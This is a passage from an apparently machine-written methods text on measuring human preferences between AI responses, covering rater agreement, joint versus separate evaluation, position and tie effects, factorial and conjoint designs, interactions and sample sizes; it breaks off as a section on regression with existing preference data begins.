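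Agreement between people varies widely with the task. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared two language models' responses to 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed on only 56% of pairs, where choosing at random would give 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.118.

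People can agree much more closely when they score responses one at a time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine annotators' scores for 300 responses. But this doesn't show that scoring is more reliable than choosing, because the correlation is high whenever the responses differ widely in quality and everyone can tell the good from the bad. Controlled pairs are designed to remove most of those differences.

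### What a majority vote hides

Raters may disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. If 60% of choices favour a warm answer over a plain one, every rater may prefer the warm answer but slip 40% of the time, or 60% of raters may always prefer it while the other 40% always prefer the plain one. In both cases, two different raters agree 52% of the time. The only way to distinguish the cases is to show the same raters the same pair again, because raters who slip repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time, while raters with settled tastes always repeat it.

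Many datasets keep only the majority's choice for each pair. With 101 raters per pair, the majority would favour the warm answer about 98% of the time in both cases. If the disagreement is only noise, taking the majority correctly removes it. If 40% of people have a lasting preference for plain answers, taking the majority removes the record of that preference, and a developer who trains on the result will make the assistant worse for two users in five. With three raters per pair, the number Bharadwaj and colleagues used, the majority would favour the plain answer about 35% of the time, so a small panel doesn't reliably remove even the noise.

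A majority vote can also make an automated judge look better than people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while individuals agreed with each other 56% of the time. This is not a like-for-like comparison, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's judgement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect for labels that people and models gave to texts. Replacing individual human coders with the majority of three raised the models' agreement with people by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, although the texts and the models' labels stayed the same. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also ran a fairer test, in which the judge replaced one annotator at a time. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the person it replaced did. This is good evidence that the judge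 is as typical as an average rater, though on average only 65% of raters sided with the majority.

An analyst should therefore keep every individual judgement and publish the split, for example "warm preferred by 60 of 100 raters" rather than just "warm preferred".

### Position, ties and blinding

Raters may favour whichever response they see first. If the warm answer always appears on the left and raters with no interest in tone pick the left one 60% of the time, the data will falsely show a 60% preference for warmth. Random placement brings the figure back to 50% on average, but chance can still leave an imbalance. Putting each version on the left for exactly half the raters prevents this.

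Randomising the order of the answers keeps a position effect from being mistaken for a preference, but position still affects the data. Suppose warmth and the left-hand position each add 0.5 points to an answer's Bradley–Terry score. Raters would then choose the warm answer 73% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. The average is 61.6%, slightly below the 62.2% that warmth alone would produce. The analyst can correct for this by recording position and including it as a term in the model.

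When analysts repeat a pair to measure self-agreement, they should reverse the order, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left would seem perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) collected human ratings of how similar two responses were, and repeated pairs in reverse order after a substantial delay. It also included "catch" pairs of identical responses, and 46 of the 48 judgements on these gave the highest possible similarity. The same check works for preferences, since a rater who often finds one of two identical texts "much better" isn't reading carefully.

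Raters need a way to report a tie, for example when two texts are identical. Without one, an indifferent rater has to guess, and the analyst can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one that is evenly divided. But people differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas from AI systems, two human annotators gave the same verdict on 44% of pairs and preferred opposite options on only 10%, so most of their disagreements were between a preference and a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in AI responses, likewise warns that differences in how often judges use ties change both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

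How ties are counted also affects the result. If 30 raters prefer the warm answer, 20 prefer the plain one and 50 call a tie, the warm answer wins 60% of the decided choices, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 30% of all judgements. All three figures are correct, but the first suggests a much more widespread preference than the third, so the analyst should report the raw counts.

Blinding means withholding information that could affect the choice but isn't part of the response. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models chose between two literary passages, one by a person and one by an AI, with authorship labels that were either correct or wrong. People chose the AI's passage 13.7 percentage points more often when the label credited it to a human. For the 13 AI models, the difference was 34.3 points. In a study of warmth, raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response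 or which version is the original.

Raters have to read the text, so they can't be blinded to its warmth, but the analyst can avoid telling them that warmth is the subject. Mixing in pairs that differ in other features helps, and the analyst can ask raters afterwards what they thought the study was about. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used a similar check. Participants judged advice without knowing its source, then marked the responses they believed an AI had written, which showed how well the blinding had worked.

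### How a side-by-side view can create the effect it measures

Even with all these precautions, controlled pairs have a deeper problem. When two responses differ by only one sentence, a reader looks at that sentence. A user who receives only one of the responses doesn't see this contrast and may hardly notice the sentence. In their review *Salience* (2021), Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer describe how high contrast draws attention involuntarily and can distort choices by distracting people from the attributes relevant to their goals.

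We can express the problem with two numbers. Let $v$ be the value of warmth to someone who reads a response alone, and let $k$ be the factor by which the side-by-side view multiplies its weight. Everything the two responses share cancels out, so the difference between their scores is

$$s_{\text{warm}} - s_{\text{plain}} = k\,v$$

If $v$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 5, the difference is 1 point and raters choose the warm answer 73% of the time. They choose it just as often if $v$ and $k$ are both 1. Only the product can be inferred from the choices, so we can't use them to distinguish a feature that people value highly from one that they value a little but pay close attention to. The extra attention affects the apparent size of the preference but not its direction, as long as $k$ is positive.

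Psychologists have studied this difference since the early 1990s. They use the term joint evaluation for when a person sees the options together, and separate evaluation for when each person sees only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but those who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller one.

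Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Comparison makes the number of entries meaningful, and so increases its influence. He tested this with two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

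| What participants knew about distortion | Evaluation | Less distortion | More discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that lower is better | Joint | $228 | $204 |
| Only that lower is better | Separate | $212 | $256 |
| The usual range as well | Joint | $222 | $186 |
| The usual range as well | Separate | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once people could judge the distortion figure by itself. This is strong evidence for Hsee's account, because he kept the players the same and changed only what people knew.

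A controlled pair is closer to a case with a single attribute, which Hsee and colleagues also tested. They asked 294 students to each rate one university applicant from her score on an unfamiliar exam. When students knew only that higher was better, they gave an applicant who scored 1,100 an average rating of 5.13 out of 10, and one who scored 1,400 an average of 5.84. When they knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the ratings were 3.04 and 8.30. Hsee and colleagues argue that people who see two such applicants side by side will always prefer the one with the higher score, even if the difference in scores wouldn't affect their ratings when they see each applicant alone.

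For AI responses, this suggests that a side-by-side view will exaggerate some features more than others. Someone reading a single answer seldom knows whether 120 words is long for the question, or whether five benefits of exercise is a full list, so length and thoroughness probably carry much more weight when answers are compared. Readers can recognize an insult without a comparison, and warmth may fall somewhere between these cases. In Yazan and colleagues' study, each participant used only one chatbot, and those with the warm one still rated it as warmer. This suggests that people can notice warmth without a comparison, but not that they care about it.

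### Choosing and experiencing

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, connected the two kinds of evaluation to a practical mistake. People usually compare options when they choose but then live with only one of them, so they may overestimate how much a difference will matter later. In one study, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some predicted their happiness for four sales figures together, and others considered only one. The scale ran from 1 to 9:

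| Copies sold | Saw all four figures | Saw one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Between 80 and 240 copies sold, happiness rose by 5.2 points for students who compared the figures and by only 0.7 for those who didn't. But comparison understated the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies, which was 1.7 points for students who compared and 5.0 for those who didn't. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree but not differences between good and bad. They also found that comparison made no difference when they replaced sales with a professor's grades, which students know how to interpret.

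In another of their experiments, students in China made a real choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one option without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71, so most choosers had picked the less enjoyable option.

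*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, reports later replications of two of the experiments. The poem-book result held up, but FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a public record of replications, classes the overall outcome as mixed. None of these experiments involved AI responses either. They give good reason to suspect that raters who compare two degrees of warmth will overstate how much the difference matters to a user, but they don't show by how much.

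Choosing can also change how much weight people give each feature. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, a reprint of work from 1988) compared choice with matching, in which a person sees two options with one value missing and fills it in so that both are equally attractive. They found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match, which is called the prominence effect. Suppose a rater says, when matching, that a warm answer with two small errors would be exactly as good as a plain one with none. She should then choose the warm answer if it has only one error. But if accuracy is the more important attribute, some raters will still choose the error-free answer.

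Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same pattern more widely. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or named an equivalent sum of money. Ratings fell in between. So asking raters *how much* better a response is doesn't avoid the effect.

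Asking raters to choose between responses may therefore overstate or understate the value of warmth. Raters give warmth all their attention in a controlled pair, where nothing else differs. They may give it too little when the less warm response is more accurate, because they then choose by accuracy.

### Pairwise judgement against single-response scoring

An alternative to pairwise comparison is to show raters one response at a time and ask for a score. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares scores from 1 to 7 that annotators gave to single responses with scores on the same scale for responses shown side by side. When converted to rankings, the two sets of scores disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators attend to different qualities in the two settings. Coarse scores may explain part of the disagreement, since two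 responses that each get a 5 alone might get a 5 and a 6 together.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied the same contrast with controlled edits. They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models as judges, but no people. The edits added what they call distractor features, which were an assertive tone, wordiness and sycophancy. In one experiment, they recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then had a language model add a distractor to the losing response while leaving its factual content, including any errors, unchanged. The judge switched its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses directly, and in 9% when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

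In another experiment, the judges had to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, so a tie was the right verdict. The judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but when they scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs.

These results favour separate scoring less strongly than they seem to. A scale that gives the same score to nine responses in ten will resist distractors, but it will also miss small, real differences. Some of the 35% may also come from the rewriting itself, which could be checked with a neutral rewrite. A further test partly addresses the first problem. Tripathi and colleagues made some responses break one, two or all three instructions, then made those responses more assertive. Direct comparison became much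 less accurate at picking the response that followed the instructions, particularly when the other response broke only one or two. Separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before, so its stability wasn't just due to insensitivity. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) had already argued that pairwise comparison amplifies the biases of automated judges, and proposed having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them.

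Whether people behave the same way is an open question, though Hsee's experiments make it plausible. The lesson also depends on what the judgements are for. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to ignore tone, so any influence of tone was an error. An analyst who wants to know whether raters like an assertive tone needs them to respond to it, but they may respond more strongly when comparing two responses than when judging one on its own.

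The case for pairwise judgement is also good. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can miss subtle differences and that raters use scales differently. One person may give a 5 where another would give a 7, and this variation obscures the effect of a feature when different people score the two versions. The variation cancels out in a side-by-side choice because the same person judges both.

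Asking raters to choose between two versions can require far fewer raters than asking them to score one. Suppose warmth raises a score by 0.3 points. Raters' general generosity varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and each judgement has a further random error with a standard deviation of 0.9. If each rater scored a single response, the analyst would need about 393 raters for each version, or 786 in all, to detect the effect with 80% power. If each rater instead chose between the two versions, about 59% would pick the warm one, and roughly 225 raters would be enough.

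Comparison can also improve judgement. A non-expert who reads one answer about drug interactions may not notice that it leaves out an important warning until she sees another answer that includes it. Hsee's dictionary buyers arguably judged better when they saw both books, since somebody who needs a dictionary should care more about its entries than its cover. Separate evaluation is closer to what a user experiences, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to what is good for her.

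### A protocol that collects both kinds

Since the two methods fail in different ways, an analyst can learn more from using both on the same responses. *When AI Gives Advice* provides a precedent. Its participants rated four unlabelled responses to each request one at a time, in random order, and then ranked them. But Hsee and colleagues point out that somebody who sees options in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare, so such ratings aren't purely separate. The following procedure keeps the two kinds of judgement further apart:

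1. Prepare many controlled pairs for warmth, over the mix of prompts that the conclusion should cover. Add pairs that differ in other features, including some where one answer contains a clear factual error.
2. Have each rater score single responses first. For any prompt she sees only one version, which the analyst assigns at random, and she doesn't know the source or the feature under study. Her first score is the purest case of separate evaluation, so analyse it separately as a check.
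3. Only then show her pairs side by side, with each version on the left half the time. Let her report a tie and say how strong her preference is.
4. Repeat some pairs after a delay of days, in reverse order, and include a few pairs of identical responses. At the end, ask what she thought the study was about.
5. Report the average difference between single scores, the counts of wins, losses and ties, and raters' agreement with themselves and with each other. Calculate the uncertainty in a way that allows for several judgements from the same rater or on the same pair.

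The two sets of results are on different scales, so the analyst can't subtract one from the other. The procedure includes factual errors so that the analyst can compare warmth with correctness within each set. Suppose that in single scores warmth is worth 0.3 points and correctness 1.5, so warmth counts for a fifth as much. If a Bradley–Terry model of the choices gives warmth 0.5 and correctness 1.0, warmth counts for half as much, and the side-by-side view has increased its relative weight. The analyst should estimate each effect from pairs that differ only in that feature, since comparing a warmer response with a more correct one would bring in the prominence effect.

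If warmth wins clearly in pairs but barely changes the scores of responses rated alone, and the study had enough raters to detect a change, then people prefer the warm version when they can compare the two, but warmth matters little to them otherwise. A developer whose users see one answer at a time should expect little benefit from adding it. If the two methods favour different versions, the analyst should first reread the pairs for differences other than warmth, because extra attention to warmth alone wouldn't reverse a preference.

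## Testing whether a feature's effect depends on its context

To find out whether a preference holds beyond the responses raters saw, an analyst has to change the part of the context she suspects the preference depends on and measure the feature's effect again.

### Varying two features together

A rater might welcome a confident tone in a correct answer and resent it in a wrong one. Correctness is then a suspected moderator, meaning something that may change the effect of the feature under study. In a factorial design, the analyst combines every level of the feature with every level of the moderator:

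| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | There is no doubt that regular exercise strengthens the heart. | There is no doubt that regular exercise weakens the heart. |
| Tentative | I think regular exercise strengthens the heart. | I think regular exercise weakens the heart. |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the four responses for each of many prompts, with the same change of tone in both columns.
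2. Ask separate readers how confident each response sounds. If the gap between confident and tentative is wider among the correct answers, a difference in effect may only reflect a stronger edit.
3. Show raters pairs from a single column, so that both answers are correct or both are wrong. Decide at random which column a rater sees for each prompt.
4. Estimate the effect of tone in each column and subtract one from the other.

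Suppose the confident version wins 69% of pairs when both answers are correct and 31% when both are wrong. The Bradley–Terry model converts a win rate $p$ into a score difference of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the confident tone raises the score of a correct answer by 0.8 and lowers the score of a wrong one by 0.8. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 1.6.

If the confident version wins 69% of pairs when the answer is correct and 31% when it is incorrect, its overall win rate depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 75% are correct, it wins 0.75 × 69% + 0.25 × 31%, or about 60% of all pairs. If 25% are correct, it wins about 40%. Two analysts studying the same raters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about confidence, each correct for the set of answers she used. With an even mix, the confident version wins half the pairs, so the raters appear indifferent to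 confidence even though they strongly prefer it in correct answers and strongly disfavor it in incorrect ones.

The analyst can also estimate everything in one model. Let $c$ be 1 for a pair of correct answers and 0 for a pair of wrong ones:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{confident wins})}{P(\text{tentative wins})} = \beta_{\text{tone}} + \beta_{\text{int}}\,c$$

Here $\beta_{\text{tone}}$ is −0.8 and $\beta_{\text{int}}$ is 1.6. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{tone}}$ is the effect of confidence in wrong answers only, though it is easy to misread as the overall effect. If the analyst codes correct pairs as +½ and wrong pairs as −½ instead, the same data give a $\beta_{\text{tone}}$ of 0, which is the average effect over an even mix of correct and wrong pairs. A reported "main effect" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coding.

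### Changes of size and changes of direction

Some interactions change only the size of an effect. In those cases, preferential independence still holds, and a developer who wanted to please raters would add the feature everywhere. When the sign reverses, as in the main example, she needs a different policy for each context, or needs to know which context she is in.

To claim that a feature's effect reverses between two contexts, the analyst has to show that the effect is above zero in one and below zero in the other. A significant interaction isn't enough, because it could also occur if the effects were +0.8 and 0.

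An experiment by Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, shows the difference between these claims. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised the user or stayed neutral. It also either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

| Chatbot's manner | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's view | Effect of adopting it |
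|---|---|---|---|
| Praising | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |

The average effect of adopting the user's view is −0.05, and Sun and Wang found no significant main effect. The interaction was significant (p = 0.033). But each mean has a standard error of about 0.2, so each difference between means has a standard error of nearly 0.3, and neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. This is moderate evidence that the effect of agreement depends on praise, and weaker evidence that it changes direction. Participants also found the two chatbots about equally complimentary, rating the praising one 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

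### How the choice of scale can create an interaction

Suppose warmth adds exactly 1 point to a response's Bradley–Terry score in every context. Against a rival with the same score as the plain version, the plain version wins 50% of the time and the warm version 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. Against a rival 2 points weaker, the win rates are 88% and 95%, a gain of only 7 points. An analyst would therefore find an interaction in the win rates but not in the scores. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, makes the same point about logistic models in general, where an interaction can be zero on the odds scale but not on the probability scale.

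The right scale depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how many more comparisons her model would win needs win rates. A researcher who wants to know whether raters' liking for warmth itself varies should use scores, as long as the Bradley–Terry model fits the data reasonably well.

The choice matters less with controlled pairs. When two responses differ only in warmth, everything else cancels, so the starting point is 50% in every context and a larger win rate always means a larger score difference. The problem mainly affects designs in which the responses also differ in other ways.

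Careless judgements can create an apparent interaction even in controlled pairs. If raters find answers about tax law tedious and guess 40% of the time, a true share of 69% falls to 61%, and an effect of 0.8 looks like one of about 0.46. The analyst might conclude that raters care less about tone in answers about tax law, when in fact they are paying less attention. Repeating some pairs in each context would reveal the guessing.

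Neither a change of scale nor random guessing can move a share from one side of 50% to the other. A well-established reversal between contexts is therefore much stronger evidence of an interaction than a difference in size.

### Conjoint experiments

Covering every combination of two features with two levels each takes only four responses per prompt, but ten such features would take 1,024. Conjoint experiments use a random sample of the combinations instead. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) recounts that the method began in mathematical psychology and became popular in market research, and that political scientists now use it to study attitudes to immigrants and electoral candidates. A respondent chooses between two profiles, each with a random level of every attribute, then repeats the task with new profiles. For AI responses, the attributes could be tone, correctness, length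 and format.

In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the standard summary of such data, the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in a profile's probability of winning when one attribute changes, with the other attributes held fixed and the result averaged over their distribution. For confidence, let $r$ stand for the other features of the response together with all the features of its rival:

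$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{r} \rho(r)\,\big[P(\text{win} \mid \text{confident}, r) - P(\text{win} \mid \text{tentative}, r)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the effect of confidence in one context, and $\rho(r)$ is how often that context occurs. The AMCE is therefore an average effect in the sense used so far, and it also depends on the mix of contexts. Fixing correctness and averaging over the other features gives one conditional AMCE for correct answers and another for wrong ones.

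To see how these quantities behave, suppose a tentative wrong answer scores 0, a confident wrong one −0.8, a tentative correct one 1.2 and a confident correct one 2.0. Half of the responses are confident, and each response meets a random rival from the same mix:

| Share of correct answers | Effect of confidence in correct answers | Effect of confidence in wrong answers | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
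| 75% | +16 points | −11 points | +9.5 points |
| 50% | +14 points | −14 points | 0 |
| 25% | +11 points | −16 points | −9.5 points |

Even the conditional effects vary down the table, although the scores stay the same, because the competing responses get weaker as more of them are wrong. Conjoint studies often draw every level equally often. An analyst who drew correct and incorrect responses equally often would get an AMCE of 0 and learn little about an assistant that is right 95% of the time. She should either draw the levels in realistic proportions or reweight the results.

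Egami and Imai (2019) proposed the average marginal interaction effect to measure interaction in these designs. It is the effect of changing a combination of features minus the average effects of changing each feature separately. In the middle row, making a correct answer confident raises its chance of winning by 14 points. The average effect of confidence is 0, so all 14 points are interaction. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) sorts respondents into clusters and gives each cluster its own coefficients for single attributes and pairs of attributes, so an attribute's effect can also depend on the rater.

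Both responses share a prompt, so the seriousness of the question can affect the preference between them only by changing how much features such as tone or length matter. It therefore belongs in the model as an interaction with those features. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against treating context variables as additional independently randomised attributes.

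Many researchers also report marginal means, which are the win rates of all profiles with a given level. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), hiring procedures in which an AI decided alone won 32% of choices, and those in which an AI made a suggestion and a human decided won 60%. The 28-point gap is close to the study's estimated AMCE of 28.7.

Marginal means are safer than AMCEs for comparing groups of raters, which is one reason *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses them. An AMCE compares a level with a reference level. Suppose two groups agree on how much they like confident and neutral answers, but only one dislikes tentative answers. If "tentative" is the reference level, the groups will appear to disagree about confident answers.

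### The dispute over what the average means

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) argues that a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) doesn't show that most people prefer the attribute, though political scientists often read it that way. The AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so it can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference.

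For example, suppose tone and correctness each have two levels, which the analyst draws equally often. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer a confident tone but consider it only when the two answers are equally correct. The other 40% prefer a tentative tone and consider correctness only when the tones match.

| Raters | Share | When tone counts | Effect of confidence on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
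| Prefer confident | 60% | Only if correctness is tied | +25 points |
| Prefer tentative | 40% | Always | −50 points |
| Everyone | 100% | | −5 points |

Tone affects the first group's choices only when correctness is tied, which happens half the time, so it has half as much influence on that group as on the second. The AMCE is therefore 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points, even though 60% of raters prefer confidence and the confident version would win 60% of controlled pairs. No rater's preference about tone reverses here, so this problem can arise without interactions between features.

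Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, reply that the AMCE measures something different and often more useful, which is an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, however much voters differ and however strong their preferences are. In the example, a developer who made all her model's answers confident would lower their win rate against that mix of rivals by 5 percentage points. The minority's strong feelings affect the result because they decide more of the choices.

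The two sides disagree mostly about interpretation. The reply holds for a leaderboard that counts wins, because the expected share of wins is what matters there. But an analyst who wants to claim that most people prefer confident answers needs controlled pairs or an estimate for each rater, as the objection implies. The supplementary materials to the reply also list a candidate's probability of winning as a separate quantity, so the expected share of votes doesn't answer every question even about elections.

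### How many judgements an interaction needs

Interactions are expensive to measure. Suppose $n$ judgements estimate the average effect with a standard error of $s$. To estimate an interaction, the analyst divides them between two contexts. Each half gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the difference between the halves has one of

$$\sqrt{2s^2 + 2s^2} = 2s$$

The required number of judgements grows with the square of the standard error. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs about 4 times the sample, and one half as large needs about 16 times. For winning shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two contexts of equal size, the total for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is roughly

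$$N = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| What the analyst wants to detect | Shares in the two contexts | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| An average preference of 60% | | 194 |
| An interaction as large as that preference (10 points) | 65% and 55% | about 745 |
| An interaction half as large (5 points) | 62.5% and 57.5% | about 3,000 |
| The interaction in the confident-tone example | 69% and 31% | about 46 |

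The last row shows that a strong reversal can be detected with few judgements. To have an 80% chance of showing that judges prefer the confident response more than 50% of the time when the answers are correct and less than 50% of the time when they are wrong, the analyst needs about 67 judgements in each context. All these figures assume independent judgements.

Using existing answers instead of a factorial design can require even more judgements. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, the analyst needs about 2.8 times as many judgements as if half were wrong, because the small number of wrong answers limits the precision of the comparison.

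A small study that finds no interaction is therefore usually weak evidence that none exists. Sun and Wang calculated that they needed at least 128 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction, and they had 224. The interaction they found was smaller, and detecting one of that size with 80% power would take about 380 participants.

Using language models in place of respondents would be much cheaper, but they seem least reliable for testing whether a feature's effect depends on its context. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies with five models, each playing the original respondents. The models came close to people's overall choice shares for single attributes in all 13 experimental set-ups. They often got the direction of an AMCE right but its size wrong, and they matched conditional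 AMCEs less well than overall ones. The models may have seen the published results in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are. However, the study used affordable models such as GPT-4o mini, so newer ones might do better.

### Choosing which contexts to test

Ten features form 45 pairs. If none of them interact, testing every pair at the 0.05 threshold will produce about two false alarms. Few studies are large enough to detect modest interactions. It is better to choose a few moderators in advance and test them properly.

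The best contexts to test are those that could plausibly reverse the feature's effect, where a reversal would change a decision. If the feature is a confident tone, correctness is an obvious choice, because confidence in a false statement can mislead. The analyst should also consider anything that differs between her test and the product. If all her prompts are casual but the assistant will answer medical questions, testing the seriousness of the prompt matters more than testing the length of the response.

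Raters' comments can suggest moderators. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 26 participants expressed scepticism about the chatbot that both praised and agreed with them, and one compared it to a "yes man". If a feature seems to matter more for some kinds of prompt in existing preference data, that pattern is also a good candidate for an experiment, though other differences between the responses could explain it.

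An analyst can't vary some moderators in isolation. She can edit an answer to make it correct or wrong, but she can't make a question casual or serious without changing its content. She should use many prompts of each kind so that no single question determines the result. Rater traits raise a similar problem. If older raters like warmth more, the reason may be their age or something correlated with it, such as less experience with chatbots.

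### Interactions measured in judgements of AI responses

Few factorial experiments have examined how people judge AI responses, and in the clearest recent ones, participants rate one response or conversation instead of choosing between two. Conjoint studies of AI responses are hard to find, and the recent conjoint experiments on hiring and regulation are about how institutions should use or govern AI.

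*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the confident-tone example. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and for about 4,100 participants it came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase like "Plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, then learned whether it was right.

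Before participants learned this, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, and Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction with correctness. But correct answers scored only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so most participants apparently couldn't tell them apart. If raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, its correctness can hardly change how they react to its confidence. In the earlier example, if raters noticed only one error in five and reacted to the other wrong answers as if they were correct, the confident version would win about 61% of the pairs of wrong answers instead of 31%.

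An interaction did appear once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when it was correct and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and Warren and colleagues report that confident errors reduced trust the most. The interaction was statistically significant but tiny, explaining about 0.1% of the variation in how much trust changed. Because confident answers had more initial trust to lose, the larger drop doesn't establish that people end up trusting a confident error less than a tentative one. The study's comparison of topics is also limited, because each topic had only one question.

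Cheng and colleagues found an interaction between style and sycophancy in the experiment with imagined personal conflicts. A human-like style raised participants' belief in the model's integrity, with a coefficient of 0.41, but the interaction with sycophancy was −0.63. The style helped less, and perhaps not at all, when the reply also told participants they were right. Participants' willingness to return to the model showed a similar interaction, although its confidence interval reached zero. In Sun and Wang's experiment, praise and agreement together also seemed less authentic than either alone. The two experiments measured different outcomes, but both suggest that friendliness can become less appealing when it accompanies too much agreement.

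Oprea and Bâra (2026) conclude more broadly, in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, that interactions between features influence preferences. Their evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 169,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt each differed little between the two groups. For example, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of both contained signs of refusal. But adding all four features to a reward model improved its predictions considerably.

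They measured the improvement with ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination:

| Information given to the model | ROC-AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Text and refusals | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 0.10 |

These results don't show that the features interact, because four features that each add a fixed amount to a response's score would also predict better together than any one alone. The separate gains in ROC-AUC add up to 0.16, more than the combined gain of 0.10, which suggests that the features carry overlapping information. That comparison doesn't rule out interactions, because gains in ROC-AUC need not add up even when effects on the score do.

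A direct test would fit the model with and without interaction terms and compare how well each version predicts preferences on new pairs. Oprea and Bâra's formula includes such terms, but they combine each feature with the model's representation of the text rather than with other features, and the paper doesn't estimate their contribution separately. Its evidence is compatible with strong, weak or no interactions between features.

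## Estimating the value of features from existing preference data

Controlled pairs and factorial designs need new responses and new raters, so analysts often start with existing judgements. But the two responses in each pair usually differ in length, tone, format and content at once. Regression can estimate how much each feature contributed to raters' choices, provided the analyst has measured the features that affect those choices.

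### From labelled responses to coefficients

Suppose she wants to know what warmth, length and lists were worth to the raters in an existing dataset. She labels every response for each feature, using a program to count words and list items and usually a language model to grade warmth. She then subtracts one response's labels from the other's, because under the Bradley–Terry model only differences can affect the choice. With $x_{A,k}$ as the amount of feature $k$ in response A, she fits a logistic regression of the choice on the differences:

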